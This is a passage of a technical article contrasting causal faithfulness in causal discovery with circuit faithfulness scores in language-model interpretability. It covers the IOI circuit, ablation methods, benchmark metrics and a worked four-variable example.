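Near-violations are also less common under this assumption. In linear models with unit-variance noise, the version that requires effects on the mean of at least λ per unit holds when and only when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value, regardless of how effects along different paths sum. With ten variables, eight of them parallel intermediaries, about 15% of models violate this version at λ = 0.01, while over 99.9% violate λ-strong-faithfulness.

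Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. It made about four errors per graph when interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise and it could fix any number of variables at once. The two comparison methods that rely on independence tests each made more errors. In separate tests with deliberate cancellations, the comparison methods made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. With shifts of only one standard deviation, the new method had no clear advantage. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method because it could request additional interventions on several variables at once, while the others worked from a fixed set of single-variable interventions.

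Recovering the full graph with this method may require fixing all but one of the variables at once, and an experimenter who can fix only a few may be unable to tell some direct effects from indirect ones. For example, intervening on one variable at a time produces the same pattern of changes in the chain A → B → C as in a graph that also has an arrow from A to C. The method also assumes causal sufficiency and needs interventions that completely override a variable's usual causes. Biologists can sometimes do this by knocking out genes, but such interventions are impossible or unethical in much of environmental and social science, where researchers still depend on independence tests.

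## Faithfulness as a score for circuits

Circuit research took the word "faithfulness" from work on explaining language-processing systems rather than from causal discovery. That work uses it more loosely to mean how accurately an explanation represents a model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveys this work and contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. If a judge relies on a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning may be the worst kind.

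Researchers had no agreed test for faithfulness in this sense, but two of the tests in the survey resemble what circuit researchers do now. Erasure deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes, or deletes the other words and checks that it doesn't. Fidelity applies when the explanation is a model, such as a decision tree, and measures how closely its decisions match the original model's. A circuit becomes such a model once researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues describe circuit faithfulness as a measure of fidelity.

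Jacovi and Goldberg also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find some input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They wanted a graded measure that could show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and a circuit score is at least graded. The term is also applied to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

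### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three criteria for judging a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They applied these criteria to how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like the earlier one in which John buys flowers for Mary. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

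A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

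The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the 144 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to steer the attention of later heads, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over the copying when researchers disable the ordinary ones.

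To score the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The MLP layers ran normally, so the test covered only attention heads. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the reported figure of 87%.

This 87% is a share of the logit difference, not the share of prompts that the circuit completes correctly or the share of relevant heads that the researchers found. The circuit makes the correct name about 22 times as likely as the other name, compared with 35 times for the full model.

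### Completeness and minimality

The backup heads showed why one criterion was not enough. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. A circuit could therefore score well on faithfulness even if it left out the backup heads, which the model uses when the name movers are disabled.

They illustrate the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, side by side and succeeds if either one does. C<sub>1</sub> alone reproduces the model's output perfectly, but it is only half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring the circuit and the model to remain similar when researchers remove the same parts from both. If S is the average score on the task, M the full model and C the circuit, then for every subset K of the circuit,

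|S(C without K) − S(M without K)| should be small.

Suppose the proposed circuit is C<sub>1</sub>, and K is all of it. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so it fails, while the model still succeeds by using C<sub>2</sub>. The difference is large, so C<sub>1</sub> is incomplete.

Minimality requires every component v of the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v there must be some set K of other components in the circuit for which

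|S(C without K and v) − S(C without K)| is large.

The circuit that contains both C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> passes this weak version of minimality. Removing one component of C<sub>1</sub> has no effect while C<sub>2</sub> is present to compensate, but it destroys the behaviour once C<sub>2</sub> is gone. A stronger version would require the removal of any single component to do damage on its own, and the combined circuit would fail it.

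The IOI circuit did well on minimality and less well on completeness. Each head had an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference for some choice of K. Wang and colleagues could not check every K for completeness, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit and the model differed only slightly. They then searched for bad cases by adding components to K one at a time, and found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. This percentage matches the headline score by coincidence.

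They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their preferred circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have been the better explanation. Testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Computing the score

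Most later work follows the same procedure, with variations at nearly every step:

1. Choose a set of prompts for the task, usually with a corrupted version of each.
2. Choose a metric that turns the model's output into a number, such as the logit difference.
3. Choose an ablation method.
4. Run the full model on the prompts and record the average metric, S(M).
5. Run it again with everything outside the circuit ablated, and record S(C).
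6. If the score needs a baseline, ablate the whole model and record S(∅), the score of the empty circuit.
7. Compare the results.

The simplest comparison is the plain ratio, which is how Wang and colleagues arrived at 87%:

plain ratio = S(C) / S(M).

The normalised ratio measures how much of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model the circuit recovers:

normalised ratio = (S(C) − S(∅)) / (S(M) − S(∅)).

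*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the normalised ratio because it puts tasks with different metrics on one scale. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0.4, the plain ratio is 3.5 / 4.0 = 87.5% and the normalised ratio is (3.5 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 86.1%.

The two are close only because 0.4 is close to zero. With the same circuit and full model, other baselines give different results:

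| Fully ablated model | Plain ratio | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| 2.0 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| −4.0 | 87.5% | 93.8% |

The baseline is strongly negative when the other name is the correct answer to the corrupted prompts, because the replacement activations then push the model towards that name. With a baseline of −4.0, a circuit that makes both names equally likely has a normalised ratio of 50% but a plain ratio of 0%. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these situations produced it.

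Both ratios depend on a metric that covers only part of the output. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions over next words:

KL(M‖C) = Σ p<sub>M</sub>(w) · ln( p<sub>M</sub>(w) / p<sub>C</sub>(w) ), summed over every word w.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The following example, which treats all other words as one, shows what it can add:

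| | "Mary" | "John" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Circuit | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

"Mary" is 30 times as likely as "John" in both rows, so the logit differences are equal and both ratios are 100%. But the circuit halves the probability of each name, and the KL divergence is about 0.20. This may not matter to someone studying how the model chooses between the names, but it should matter to someone studying how the model completes the sentence.

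KL divergence can also be computed without knowing the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against evaluations that rely on correct answers supplied by people, because a good explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. But a divergence such as 0.20 is hard to interpret by itself. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) therefore converts the divergence to a score of 1 − KL / KL<sub>cut</sub>, where KL<sub>cut</sub> is the divergence after cutting every edge. If KL<sub>cut</sub> were 1.0, the circuit in the example would score about 80%.

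### What an average hides

A circuit can match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. Suppose there are two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 8 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% |

On the first prompt the circuit's logit difference is twice as large as it should be, and on the second the circuit doesn't distinguish the names. The errors cancel, so the score is perfect. Averaging the absolute errors would give 4 instead of 0. Averaging the KL divergence over prompts also avoids the problem, because the divergence is never negative.

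Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Ratios that large arise when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. When they occur, it matters whether we average before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6, dividing the averages gives 88%, but averaging the two ratios gives 338%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially. Dividing the averages is more stable, but neither method prevents cancellation, and both give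 100% in the table above.

Causal scrubbing, a stricter test developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, can fail for the same reason. The researcher claims that each part of a network computes something specific, and the test swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the claim is correct. Suppose a model receives two random bits and should report whether they differ, but always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. If a researcher wrongly claims that it returns the second bit, the test swaps in other inputs with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The output is then random too, but it is still right half the time, so the average error doesn't change and the false claim passes.

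The same problem can arise with a model that does better than guessing. For example, a model might add several digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but always give an answer that is 2 too high. The claim that it ignores the final number is false, yet swapping that number at random leaves the average error at 2, because the error falls to 0 on a quarter of the inputs, rises to 4 on another quarter and stays at 2 on the rest. In both examples, the ablated model can offset its new errors only because the original model makes mistakes that ablation can correct. A logit difference has no maximum, so a circuit's score can exceed the full model's even on prompts that the model already gets right.

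Averages are still defensible for some purposes, such as explaining why a model does well on a task overall. Random interference that cancels out across prompts may not be worth explaining in that case, and a circuit that omits it would score badly on KL divergence for an unimportant reason. But a claim about how the model handles individual prompts needs per-prompt evidence.

### How much the choice of ablation matters

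By 2024, researchers had published circuits for several tasks, each with its own way of testing them. Miller and colleagues described an ablation method as a combination of six choices:

- the level of detail in the computation graph, such as layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- the replacement value, such as zero or an average;
- whether to ablate at every position in the text, or to spare the positions where the circuit is supposed to act;
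- whether to put corrupted activations into a normal run, or normal activations into a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or its complement.

They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same six choices. Even the last two choices produce different tests. Ablating the complement in a normal run should preserve the behaviour, and so should restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. Researchers have used both tests to measure circuit faithfulness, but restoring the circuit lets information from the normal prompt leave its components along edges outside the circuit.

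Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, varying one thing at a time. In the table, A is the correct name and B is the repeated one, so a sentence whose names appear in the order John, Mary, John, Mary is labeled BABA.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample activations instead of averaging them | Lower (not statistically significant for edges) |
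| Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at those positions, the method that best fits the description. The median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues suggest that this result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

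Two other published circuits were also sensitive. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model with four attention layers, and ablating its edges with mean activations gave much better scores than using resampled ones. The other recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Under resampling, its accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacement activations came from athletes in a different sport and pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Under mean ablation, even the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. The original study of this circuit aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a full circuit, so the result does not refute it.

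Hanna and colleagues, writing the same year, expected mean ablation and resampling to give similar results. The retests suggest that whether they do depends on the circuit.

Some of the sensitivity has a reasonable explanation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. The program calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit must include the edge. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the correct circuit can leave the edge out. Earlier work had judged three discovery algorithms imperfect because it compared circuits found by resampling with a reference based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation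 for both, all three algorithms recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues write, "The ablation partly determines the task." Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to explain how the model produces the right name from scratch, including how it knows that a name should come next, whereas under mean ablation over similar sentences it has to explain only how the model picks the name. This explains why different replacement values can support different circuits, but not why the score should depend on how many prompts go into the average or on which name comes first.

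The effect of name order has since appeared in circuits that Wang and colleagues did not design. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method, keeping 5% of edges, to find separate circuits in GPT-2 for ABBA prompts, BABA prompts, a general set of two-person prompts and prompts in the passive voice. All four circuits scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Even the ABBA circuit scored −0.12 on the prompts used to find it and 0.20 on BABA prompts. These scores are too low for any of the four to be a good account of the task, but the shared pattern suggests that ABBA prompts are harder for circuits in general.

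### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers have also judged circuits by how many components they share with a published one. Hanna and colleagues tested whether this overlap could replace a direct measure of circuit faithfulness. They studied edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each edge, so that researchers need not test GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges one at a time. The circuits it finds overlap heavily with circuits found by hand, which had seemed good evidence that the method worked.

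Its scores were still often poor. On a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges. The method had given too little weight to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and the other components were of little use without it. Overlap measures count all edges equally, so leaving out one essential edge barely lowers the result. Hanna and colleagues proposed a variant that averages gradients over several blends of the normal and corrupted inputs. It ranked this edge correctly and scored at least as well as the original method on all six tasks.

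Overlap is also symmetrical, but one circuit can be more faithful on another's task than the reverse. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming categories (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") with one for naming countries (completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania"). The circuits shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains part of the difference. Two circuits for number tasks had a similar overlap, 64%, and each worked well on the other's task.

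Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated with circuit faithfulness at 0.86, and circuits with almost nothing in common rarely worked on each other's tasks. But moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness, and any comparison with a published circuit assumes that the published circuit is right.

Hanna and colleagues also reported that, on the category task, one variant of their method reached full circuit faithfulness, while circuits based on actual interventions did not. They suspected that the variant's circuit reached this score by leaving out important heads that work against the correct answer. They thought that measuring overlap with a trustworthy reference circuit, if one existed, might help detect such omissions. They expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, but did not prove it.

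### Recovering performance and matching the model

Whether a circuit should include components that lower performance depends on what the score is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that researchers were using one term for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted to find every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. Many studies mixed the two goals, for example by searching for both helpful and harmful components and then rewarding only good performance.

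The benchmark gives each goal its own metric. Both start from the normalised ratio, f, and both evaluate a discovery method over a range of circuit sizes, so that results do not depend on where a researcher sets the cut-off. If C<sub>k</sub> is the circuit that the method returns when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, the metrics are:

- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C<sub>k</sub>) dk, from k = 0 to 1;
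- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C<sub>k</sub>)| dk, from k = 0 to 1.

CPR is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and estimate both areas from those measurements.

Suppose one method's circuits score about 1.5 at nearly every size, and another's score about 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5). The first may have found the heads that promote the right answer and left out the ones that oppose it. Such circuits are useful to someone who wants to know what makes the model succeed, but they describe the model less accurately, so CMD is closer than CPR to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness.

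*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. Such a method ranks a strongly harmful component near the top and includes it early, which lowers f and so raises CMD. The objection is strongest for small circuits, because a larger circuit that contains the strong helpful and harmful components should come close to the full model and have a low CMD.

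Both metrics still have the averaging problem if f is computed from logit differences averaged over prompts. The circuit that scored 8 and 0 would have f = 1 (assuming a baseline of zero), which adds nothing to CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, describes a CMD of zero as no difference from the full model "with respect to predicting the correct answer", but the rest of the output may still differ.

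### Scores and removal tests in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for a Llama 3.1 model, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence at the last position in the text. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the normalised ratio with mean ablation, and its set-up shows why the baseline needs care. The paper scores a circuit of MLP neurons by ablating only the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact, but its baseline ablates all the heads and MLP neurons. The circuit's score therefore includes whatever the heads and earlier layers contribute, and even a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

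Researchers now often also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. The reason, according to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), is that a circuit may be able to support the behaviour even though the intact model does not depend on it, because other components can compensate. The paper's "kill" score equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything. In the model with two identical circuits, C<sub>1</sub> has perfect circuit faithfulness and a kill score of 0.

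*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a similar test called completeness. It is much weaker than Wang and colleagues' criterion because it amounts to checking a single K, the whole circuit, instead of every subset. The paper also measures minimality as the proportion of edges in the circuit, which shows how small a circuit is but not whether each part is necessary.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when removing it does relatively little damage. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), researchers kept selected attention heads in a Llama model with about three billion parameters and set the others to zero. For several languages, a comparison method found the heads with the highest circuit faithfulness, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the heads in the researchers' own circuit. The researchers suggest that a high score under zero ablation can reflect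 redundancy or the removal of other heads that had been interfering. Their scores also varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, so they used zero ablation only as a secondary check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also compares the effects of removing circuits under zero and mean ablation.

Papers also often compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random counterparts. Khadka combines this check with a removal test. He trained a single program to prune circuits for twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and then applied it to seven new tasks. After brief further training, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges, out of roughly 32,000, with scores between 0.89 and 0.995. Removing the circuits it had found before the further training left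 almost nothing of the behaviour, and random circuits of equal size scored zero. Comparison with random circuits is a weak test, since it rules out only the possibility that any circuit of that size would do.

*Slaying the Hydra* also combines scores across circuit sizes differently. CPR and CMD give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the range. Seven of the benchmark's ten sizes fall in the other 10%, and researchers usually want circuits much smaller than 10% of the edges. The paper's circuit recognition score gives more weight to small circuits, so a method cannot score well mainly through circuits that contain most of the model.

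## How the two notions differ and whether either implies the other

Causal faithfulness and circuit faithfulness differ in what they describe, how researchers establish them and what they are for.

| | Causal faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| What has the property | A distribution, relative to its true causal graph | A circuit that a researcher has chosen |
| How researchers establish it | They assume it, though they can detect some violations | They measure it |
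| Possible values | True or false | A number, which can be below 0% or above 100% |
| Kind of evidence | Independences in an undisturbed system (observational) | Outputs after ablation (interventional) |
| What it depends on | Which variables the graph includes | The prompts, the metric and the ablation method |
| What follows if it fails | A discovery algorithm may return the wrong graph, sometimes without warning | The circuit does not reproduce the model's output in that test |

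Causal faithfulness either holds or fails, and it can fail without anyone noticing. The λ-strong version adds a threshold, which a distribution either meets or doesn't. Circuit faithfulness is a score with no natural pass mark, so a circuit fails only by a standard that someone has set. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 3.48 and another 0.07, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

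The two notions also rest on different kinds of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard ranking from causal inference. Observations show which things go together, interventions show what changes when something else is changed, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. Independences belong to the first level and ablation results to the second. A circuit score still need not identify more than independences can, because the level of the evidence does not determine whether only one answer fits it. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of ablating a circuit as an effect of the chosen ablation, "not yet a unique localisation".

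### A premise and a measurement

Causal faithfulness is a premise in a theorem about recovering graphs. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, list it as an axiom alongside the Markov condition and a minimality condition. Their minimality condition, unlike minimality for circuits, says that removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) still lists causal faithfulness among the field's common assumptions, with the Markov condition, causal sufficiency and the absence of cycles. Together, these four make the Markov equivalence class of the true graph identifiable.

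An example with four variables shows how much the causal faithfulness assumption contributes. Four variables allow 543 DAGs, of which 24 link every pair of variables. These 24 imply no independences, so no data could rule them out under the Markov condition alone. If we also assume causal faithfulness, a single independence rules out all 24.

No comparable theorem shows that a circuit with a high faithfulness score is the right one. Such a theorem would have to establish that the task is identifiable, in the sense defined in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In that framework, a researcher specifies a set of candidate explanations, the questions they should answer and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. For circuit faithfulness, the candidates are subgraphs,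 and the error is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

This definition does not guarantee a single best subgraph. Whether one exists depends on the network and the task, so researchers have to show it case by case. A score of 95% for one candidate does not show how well the others would do.

### Why neither implies the other

A high circuit score does not imply causal faithfulness. The whole network counts as a circuit, and it always scores 100%, whatever the distribution of its activations, because there is nothing outside it to ablate. For example, a network that computes whether two random bits differ violates causal faithfulness, like the coin flips in the earlier example, but still scores 100%.

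Causal faithfulness does not imply a high circuit score either, because researchers can always choose a bad circuit. For example, the empty circuit has a normalised ratio of 0% by definition, even when the network's distribution is faithful to its graph.

These extreme cases settle the logical question, but nobody would publish either circuit. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that researchers should weigh circuit faithfulness and completeness against simplicity, because the whole network trivially scores best on the first two. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly treats fit to the data as one virtue of an explanation among several. Yet even when causal faithfulness holds, a small circuit can pass a test without being the one that the network uses, as a model with four variables shows.

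### Two circuits in a model that satisfies causal faithfulness

Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the other variables be:

- A = X + N<sub>A</sub>
- B = X + N<sub>B</sub>
- Y = 2A + 3B + N<sub>Y</sub>

The three noise terms are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. We can think of this as a tiny network with input X and internal units A and B, whose answer is the sign of Y. Its graph has the arrows X → A, X → B, A → Y and B → Y.

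To check causal faithfulness, we compare the graph's d-separations with the independences in the distribution. It is enough to check single pairs of variables. There are six pairs, each with four possible conditioning sets, which makes 24 cases. Only two are d-separations: A from B given X, and X from Y given both A and B. The Markov condition guarantees independence in those two cases, and causal faithfulness requires dependence in the other 22.

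Most cases where Y is not in the conditioning set are straightforward. The noise can take any value, so neither A nor B reveals X with certainty, and knowing X still changes what we should expect of the other variables. Y also rises with A and with B, whatever else we know.

Conditioning on Y takes more care, because Y is a collider and conditioning on it could create a dependence that cancels another. The expected values of A and B are:

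| What we know | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (2X + Y) / 7 | (3Y − X) / 14 |
| X, Y and the other unit | 0.2X + 0.4(Y − 3B) | 0.1X + 0.3(Y − 2A) |

X appears in all four expressions, so it remains informative about both units. A and B are dependent given Y. For example, when Y is about 5, X is almost certainly +1, and a higher A then goes with a lower B. The correlation between A and B given both X and Y is −0.85. All 22 dependences are present, so causal faithfulness holds.

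The table gives three metrics for the circuits that keep only A or only B and set the other unit to zero. Mean ablation gives the same results because A and B both average zero. The first metric is how often the circuit gives the full network's answer. The second is the circuit's average X·Y as a share of the full network's average. X·Y is positive when the answer is right and stands in for the logit difference. The third is Khadka's score, which we compute from the KL divergence by treating Y as a logit difference between two answers and ignoring the noise.

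| Circuit | Typical output when X = +1 | Same answer as the full network | Share of average signed output | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| {A} | 2 | Almost 100% | 40% | 85% |
| {B} | 3 | Almost 100% | 60% | 96% |
| Empty | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Either unit alone gives the wrong answer on fewer than one in a billion billion inputs. Two circuits that share no internal units therefore both pass an accuracy test, even though causal faithfulness holds.

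Causal discovery would be better here at finding the units that affect the output. Given the Markov condition, causal faithfulness, causal sufficiency and perfect independence tests, the data narrow the 543 possible DAGs to three. These differ only in the arrows between X and the two units (A ← X → B, A → X → B or A ← X ← B). All three contain A → Y ← B, so causal discovery would show that both units affect Y. The accuracy test accepts a circuit that leaves out either unit, because the sign of the typical output stays the same. Dropping B, for example, reduces that output from 5 to 2.

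### How the result depends on the test

The average signed output does distinguish the circuits, and only {A, B} reaches 100% among the four in the table, but that result depends on the model. Suppose we added two more units, C and D, that also equal X plus noise, and changed the output to 2A + 3B + C − D plus noise. The average contributions of C and D cancel, so {A, B} and the circuit with all four units would both score 100%. A graded metric can therefore rule out some circuits that pass on accuracy, but more than one circuit can still get a perfect score.

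The ablation method also matters. Suppose we replace the missing unit with its value on an input of the opposite sign. Circuit {A} then produces about 2X − 3X = −X, so its answer is almost always wrong. Circuit {B} produces about 3X − 2X = X and is still right more than 99% of the time. With replacements from randomly chosen inputs, {A} is right about half the time. The choice of ablation method doesn't affect causal faithfulness, which depends on the distribution of the intact model.

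Different metrics can also rank real circuits differently. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found for tasks in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, then tested it on new prompts, for most tasks by measuring how often it gave the full model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The circuit with the better KL score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The rankings can differ partly because a small change in the output can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere can leave it the same.

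The choice of ablation made a bigger difference in another experiment by Geng and colleagues. They altered a published circuit for comparing years to create many circuits of the same size. The KL score ranked about 4% of pairs incorrectly when the ablation replaced activations with those from other prompts, and 53% when it replaced them with zeros. Geng and colleagues judge the KL score against performance on new prompts, but they measure that performance with an ablation too. Circuit {A} would perform almost perfectly by such a standard if the ablation used zeros, so agreement on answers can't show that a circuit is complete.

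### Breaking causal faithfulness without changing the answers

Changing one weight in the example makes causal faithfulness fail while leaving the circuits almost unchanged. The table of expected values shows that X and B are only weakly related once Y is known. A higher X raises B directly, but it also accounts for more of Y, so the expected noise in B is lower. These two effects nearly cancel. If the weight is changed so that Y = 2A + 2.5B + N<sub>Y</sub>, they cancel exactly, and the expected value of B given X and Y no longer depends on X. X and B are then independent given Y, even though an arrow joins them.

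This differs from the earlier example of cancelling paths, in which two effects of one variable on another added up to zero. Here X has a strong effect on B, and the cancellation appears only when we condition on Y.

The change barely affects the circuits' performance. With zero ablation, {A} and {B} still give the right answer almost every time, and their shares of the average signed output move from 40% and 60% to about 44% and 56%. Small circuits can therefore pass an accuracy test whether or not causal faithfulness holds. The empty circuit fails that test in both models.

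The example also works with larger noise. If the standard deviation of every noise term is 0.5, the expected values in the table stay the same, causal faithfulness still holds, and each circuit still agrees with the full network on more than 95% of inputs. This matters because the original model could be said to satisfy causal faithfulness only in a technical sense. Its noise is so small that the sign of A almost always matches X, so some of the 22 dependences are far too weak for a general independence test to detect in any realistic sample. With the larger noise, the sign of A differs from X about 2% of the time, which leaves X noticeably uncertain when A is known.

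Without the noise, however, A and B would be exact copies of X, which would violate causal faithfulness for the same reason that the exact flame gauge does in the grill example. Most trained networks have no internal noise of this kind.

### What the two notions share

Both notions relate a graph to something observable. Causal faithfulness relates the arrows of a causal graph to the dependences in a distribution, and circuit faithfulness relates a subgraph to a network's outputs. In both cases, it is easy to forget that a graph can match what is observed without being right.

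*Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data* (2024) makes a mistake of this kind about causal faithfulness. It defines faithfulness as the assumption that all and only the true causal links appear in the data, and takes this to mean that there are no hidden common causes. Its example is a data set on smoking and lung cancer that omits a genetic vulnerability linked to both. But the absence of hidden common causes is a separate assumption, called causal sufficiency. If the gene affects both smoking and cancer, the two should be dependent, because the path through the gene is open. The distribution of all three variables can still be faithful to a graph that includes the gene.

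Even when every assumption holds, a graph that matches the distribution may be wrong. For example, the 2A + 3B distribution is faithful to all three DAGs in its equivalence class, and one of them contains A → X, which would mean that changing the internal unit A changes the network's input.

For circuits, the corresponding mistake is to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that the circuit is the network's mechanism. Lin and Liu object that faithfulness shows only that a description is consistent with the model, not that the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour.

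A faithful circuit can leave out edges that affect the output. Circuit {A}, for example, leaves out the edge from B to Y, which carries 60% of the average signed output. The shared word "faithful" makes it easier to assume that omitted edges do nothing, because when a distribution satisfies the Markov condition and causal faithfulness, a missing arrow in its causal graph means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

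## What the causal assumption means inside a network

Researchers who study a trained network already have its computation graph, so they do not need causal faithfulness to find out which components feed which. But they make a related inference when they conclude that a component contributes nothing because ablating it changed nothing. This resembles the step in causal discovery from finding that two variables are independent to concluding that no arrow joins them.

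### Activations that the input fixes

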